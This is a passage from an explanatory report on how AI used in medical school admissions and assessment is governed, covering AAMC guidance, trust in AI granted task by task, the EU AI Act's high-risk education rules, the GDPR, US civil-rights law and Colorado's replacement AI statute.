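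Some evidence suggests that AI policies do not reach the people they are for. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* reports a survey in which 92 percent of respondents did not know, or were unsure about, their medical school's AI policies. Only 49 of the 347 students and residents invited took part, so the figure is imprecise. Some respondents may also have been unsure because their school had no clear policy.

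The AAMC has recognised that written rules are not enough. Its *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025), though itself a guideline, sensibly urges schools to go "beyond policies" and set up formal risk assessments, audits of AI outputs and a process for vetting new tools.

Researchers could test whether guidelines work without much difficulty. They could repeat the audit by Rush and colleagues every year and record whether each school tells applicants about AI, tests its tools and publishes the results. They could separate a guideline's effect from the general trend by offering a random half of volunteer schools practical help following it, then comparing the two groups a year later. If the schools with help did no more auditing than the others, the profession would know it needed stronger measures.

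### Trust granted task by task

General principles do not specify how closely a school should supervise a particular tool. *Entrustment and EPAs for artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues that the AAMC includes in its reading list, proposes deciding how much to trust AI separately for each task, as supervisors do with trainees. An EPA, or entrustable professional activity, is a unit of work such as taking a patient's history. Supervisors reduce their oversight of an activity as the trainee shows competence in it, and trust in one activity does not extend to another.

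The table applies this idea to an invented system that marks students' notes after an OSCE.

| Level of trust | Trainee taking a history | Software marking notes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watches a physician | Marks notes in the background, and nobody uses the results |
| Full supervision | Takes the history with a physician in the room | Faculty mark every note before seeing the software's mark |
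| Partial supervision | Works alone, then a physician checks the key findings | Faculty mark a random sample and all notes near the pass mark |
| Independence | Works alone and asks for help when needed | Marks count unless a student appeals |

Schools could use evidence to decide the software's level. It would have to perform well at one level before moving up to the next, and it would move back down if its errors increased. A school could trust it to mark a checklist without also trusting it to judge empathy.

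The comparison with trainees has limits, and independence should be much harder for software to earn. A resident who can take a good history can almost certainly still do so a few days later, but a vendor may replace the model in that time. Trust should therefore apply to a particular version and lapse when the model or its instructions change. Trainees can also say when they are unsure, whereas software may give a wrong mark with no warning, and the same fault can affect every student in the year.

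Ahmed and Khayal propose a related system that rates proofreading as low risk, AI tutors as medium risk, and admissions and high-stakes examinations as high risk. For the high-risk group, they recommend independent AI ethics boards and formal tests for bias. They present the system as a concept that still needs testing.

A school needs to judge an AI tool's risk and its trustworthiness separately. An accurate marking system may deserve more trust than an inaccurate one, but it still needs careful checks as long as its marks can make a student fail. The risk can also change after the school has approved a tool, for example when practice marks start to count towards grades.

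### Flexible principles or firm requirements

The AAMC calls its education principles "foundational yet flexible" and argues that each school has its own mission, culture and curriculum. Schools also differ in size and funding. A rule that suits a school with 13,000 applicants could waste effort at one with a tenth as many.

Flexible guidance is also faster to change. The AAMC revised its education principles within seven months. The LCME was seeking comments on a new version of its curriculum standard in November 2025, approved it in February 2026 and will apply it from July 2027. Thalamus switched Cortex to an LLM in less time than that, so a detailed rule written for the original Cortex might not have fitted the LLM version.

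Ahmed and Khayal warn that students may respond to heavy restrictions by hiding their use of AI, which leaves teachers unable to help them use it well. Strict rules can also be unenforceable, like the AMCAS ban on AI-written essays.

The main criticism of flexible principles is that almost anyone can claim to follow them. The AAMC said that Cortex, a tool from its partner Thalamus, aligned with the AAMC's selection principles. When Cortex then showed wrong grades, nobody could say whether it had breached any of the principles, because they set no maximum error rate and require no independent test.

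Flexibility is easier to justify for methods than for basic duties. Schools may need different pilots, committees and software, but any school can tell applicants that it uses AI, record which version it used and name a person who will investigate complaints. Publishing the results of an audit takes little extra work once a school has done one. The LCME could require all of this without naming a particular technology, so the rule would not become outdated when the software changed.

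## Laws that govern AI in admissions and assessment

Some of what professional bodies recommend is already law in the European Union, although schools do not have to comply with most of it yet. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for software that selects or marks students. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but less than a month before then the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. The United States has no comparable federal law and relies mainly on decades-old civil-rights statutes.

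### Educational uses the Act calls high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" ones. Education is on the list because AI systems used there can shape a person's career and ability to earn a living, according to the European Commission's *Recital 56*. The table pairs the four educational uses, as worded in the Act and reproduced by Media and Learning (2026), with invented medical examples.

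| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Determining admission, or assigning people to institutions | A model ranks applicants to a medical school |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | An LLM marks OSCE notes that count towards a grade |
| Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | Software recommends whether a student is ready for clerkships |
| Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Software watches students through their webcams in a remote examination |

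According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, draft guidelines from the European Commission say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. US admissions leaders often say that their software only recommends and people decide, but that argument would not exempt a European school from the high-risk rules.

Software can be exempt from the high-risk duties if its role is minor, such as doing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so a model that scores applicants is not exempt.

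The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that extracts information from transcripts and organises it for reviewers as exempt. Much of what Cortex does for residency programs fits this description, but it showed wrong grades while doing this work. The exemption seems to rest on the assumption that organising an application has no real influence on the decision, which is true only if the software organises it correctly. Cortex also compares each grade with those of classmates, which a regulator might well consider profiling.

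The draft classes AI marking as high-risk only when it counts towards a grade. Feedback that only helps students improve is not high-risk unless a teacher later uses it to decide a grade. A system like UT Southwestern's could therefore become high-risk if practice marks start to count towards grades.

The cheating category covers supervised tests, so it excludes plagiarism checks on homework. It would also exclude a detector such as GPTZero when a school uses the tool to check application essays. However, the detector could count as an admissions system if its result helped decide who got in.

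The draft's exemption for AI used to confirm a supervisor's existing suspicion that a student cheated is hard to defend. The Commission regards such AI as merely improving on completed human work, but at Dartmouth the misleading technical evidence came after a faculty member's report. The exemption also fits poorly with the rule on profiling, since the AI in the Commission's example analyses how the student types and moves the mouse.

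### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A school could not use software to infer anxiety from a student's face in an OSCE video. The medical exception is unlikely to apply, because the purpose would be to mark the student, not to treat them.

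The ban on emotion recognition probably does not cover an LLM that checks a typed transcript for empathetic phrases. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes, defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as facial images. The LLM would also be assessing what the student said, which may differ from what they felt. It would still be high-risk if its marks counted toward the student's result.

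### What applies when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, blames delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions, and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| August 2, 2026 | The right to an explanation, at least formally |
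| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in education and employment |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments also weakened the duty on staff knowledge. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

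A high-risk system already in use before December 2, 2027, has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption does not apply to systems intended for public authorities. It does extend to new customers, because a supplier may keep selling an unchanged model it first sold before the deadline. A private medical school could therefore buy an old ranking model in 2028 and avoid the high-risk duties as long as nobody redesigned it. The amendments do not specify whether retraining a model on newer applicants counts as a significant change.

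### Duties of the supplier and the school

Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority. In a simple purchase, the supplier is the provider and the school is the deployer.

The supplier must manage risks, write technical documentation and make sure the training and test data are relevant and representative. It must also look for biases in the data and try to correct them. EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists further duties, including registering the system, keeping its automatic logs and fixing faults. Before selling the system, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

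Suppliers of educational software do this assessment themselves. Of the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. A mistaken or careless supplier can therefore approve its own product, although a national authority can later ask for the documents.

The school has to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes the rule on human oversight, which requires people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The school must also make sure any input data it controls is suitable. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it has to tell people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they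 first use such a system.

The supplier has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and override it. The Act specifically says they should be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but awareness is unlikely to be enough, because physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training on AI. The Act also does not require anyone to read every application that a model would reject.

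### A worked example

Suppose a public medical school in the EU receives 2,000 applications. It ranks them with a model bought from a US company and interviews 600 applicants. It also writes its own prompts and rubrics so that a general-purpose LLM can mark students' OSCE notes, and the marks count towards their grades.

The US company has to follow the Act because it supplies a system in the EU. The school is probably both provider and deployer of the marking software, since it turned a general tool into an examination marker.

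| Duty | Ranking model | OSCE marking |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data for bias | Company | School |
| Write the documentation, assess conformity and register the system as provider | Company | School |
| Appoint competent people to oversee the system | School | School |
| Tell applicants or students that it uses AI | School | School |
| Explain an individual decision on request | School | School |

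The company's hardest task is to judge its training data. If it trained the model on the school's past decisions, it needs to find out whether those decisions were fair. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify whether selection rates or error rates should be equal across groups.

The school does not train the LLM, so the data rules probably apply only to the notes the school uses to test it. These notes should come from the range of students the system will mark, including non-native speakers.

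The school also needs information about the LLM that only its developer has. The amendments require the developer to provide documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If it has, the school would be wise to choose another LLM.

If the school started using both systems in autumn 2026, most of these duties would not apply to it yet. If the systems count as intended for public authorities, the company and the school would have until August 2030 to comply, or less time if either system's design changed significantly after December 2, 2027. Replacing the LLM with a newer one might count as a significant change.

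### What students do with AI

A student's use of a chatbot to explain a disease falls outside the education category. The European Commission excludes AI that students choose to use for informal learning, unless that learning leads to a recognised qualification. The Act also exempts individuals from the duties of a deployer when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

A student who asks a chatbot to diagnose someone on the ward may not qualify for the personal exemption, because a real patient is involved. The use still falls outside the education category, since the chatbot is not evaluating the student. Other laws protect the patient's data, and software that its maker intends for diagnosis may be a medical device subject to separate safety rules.

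The education rules therefore mostly concern the first two ethical questions, fairness and the correction of errors. They do little about never-skilling, because a student can rely on a chatbot throughout medical school without anyone using a high-risk educational system.

### Data-protection rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and in one respect it protects applicants better than the AI Act does. It generally prohibits basing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

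In the example, the model ranks 1,400 applicants too low for an interview. If nobody looks at their files, the school must qualify for one of the exceptions. Approving the list in bulk would probably not change this, because human involvement has to be meaningful. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on that score. The company that ranks the applicants may therefore be making automated decisions too.

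Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances than the GDPR does, but sets stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

### Civil-rights law in the United States

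US civil-rights law applies whether a person or a computer program makes the decision. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, Title IX covers sex, and other statutes cover disability. A program that deducted points from applicants who were women or had foreign surnames, as the one at St George's did, would be illegal. A race-based preference of the kind the Supreme Court rejected in *SFFA v. Harvard* would also be illegal.

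A model is harder to challenge if it uses neither race nor sex but still rejects one group at a higher rate, which US lawyers call disparate impact. In the invented example near the beginning of this report, a screening model recommended 33 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.75. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted for employment in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but a school could still defend a method it needed.

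In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. A medical school applicant who suspects unintended bias is therefore unlikely to get federal help.

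Residency applicants have stronger protection because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the employment law, and a president cannot remove it by executive order. They can still sue, but they would need evidence of how a program treated other applicants. EU and British law have a similar rule that prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination in education.

### Colorado's replacement law

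In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on high-risk AI, including AI used in education, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* lists education enrolment among those decisions.

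ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the state dropped the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

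The law is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then, but the AI company xAI is challenging it in court. According to LawFuel, xAI has up to 28 days after the rules are final to request an injunction, and the state cannot enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request. If the rules became final on December 31, xAI could file as late as January 28, and enforcement might not begin before mid-February. The Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws adds to the uncertainty.

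Colorado's law may also have little immediate effect on medical admissions, since none of the three US medical schools known to have screened applicants with AI is in the state. California's privacy rules on automated decisions will also cover education from January 2027, but they apply to for-profit businesses, and most medical schools are public or non-profit.

### Whether the rules are too burdensome

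Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly postponed the problem. The European Union acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that industry opposition may have influenced the repeal.

The objection is partly valid for schools. Zucker's model saves about 1,000 hours of reading a year, so a compliance programme that took half of one employee's time would use up most of the time saved. A school that builds its own software also takes on the supplier's duties, which may push schools towards commercial products that their staff understand less well.

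The Act can also burden fairly safe uses. NYU's residency model only looked for good candidates among people the directors had already turned down, but in Europe it would probably still count as high-risk because it profiles applicants. Lighter duties would make sense for software that can only add candidates.

But a careful school would do much of the work anyway, such as testing a model before using it and keeping records. The better complaint is that schools cannot plan well when the standards are late and the deadlines move.

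### Whether applicants have a practical remedy

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The explanation covers the role of the AI and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the right can apply even when a person made the final decision.

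It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as August 2, 2026, which the postponement did not change, but the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without explanations. AlgoSoc doubts that the new right to an explanation will change much in practice, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar one. At St George's, an honest explanation would have revealed the penalty for a surname. An explanation of a modern model might instead mention a proxy that sounds legitimate, such as few shadowing hours. The school may also have filled its places before the explanation arrives.

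Applicants can't ask about software unless they know it exists. Chad Markey could not find out which of the 82 residency programs he applied to had used Cortex. In Europe, the programs would have to tell him once the duties apply, but only if Cortex counted as high-risk. The draft exemption for extracting grades might mean that it did not.

Applicants can complain to a national authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to compensation or a new decision. They may have more success through a public equality body, as Collier and Burke did in 1986. The amended Act lets these bodies obtain a system's documentation through the national authority, but to find unequal treatment, the bodies would also need to know applicants' ethnicity. The amendments allow schools to use this information to check for bias when no other data would suffice, under strict safeguards, but do not require them to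 do so.
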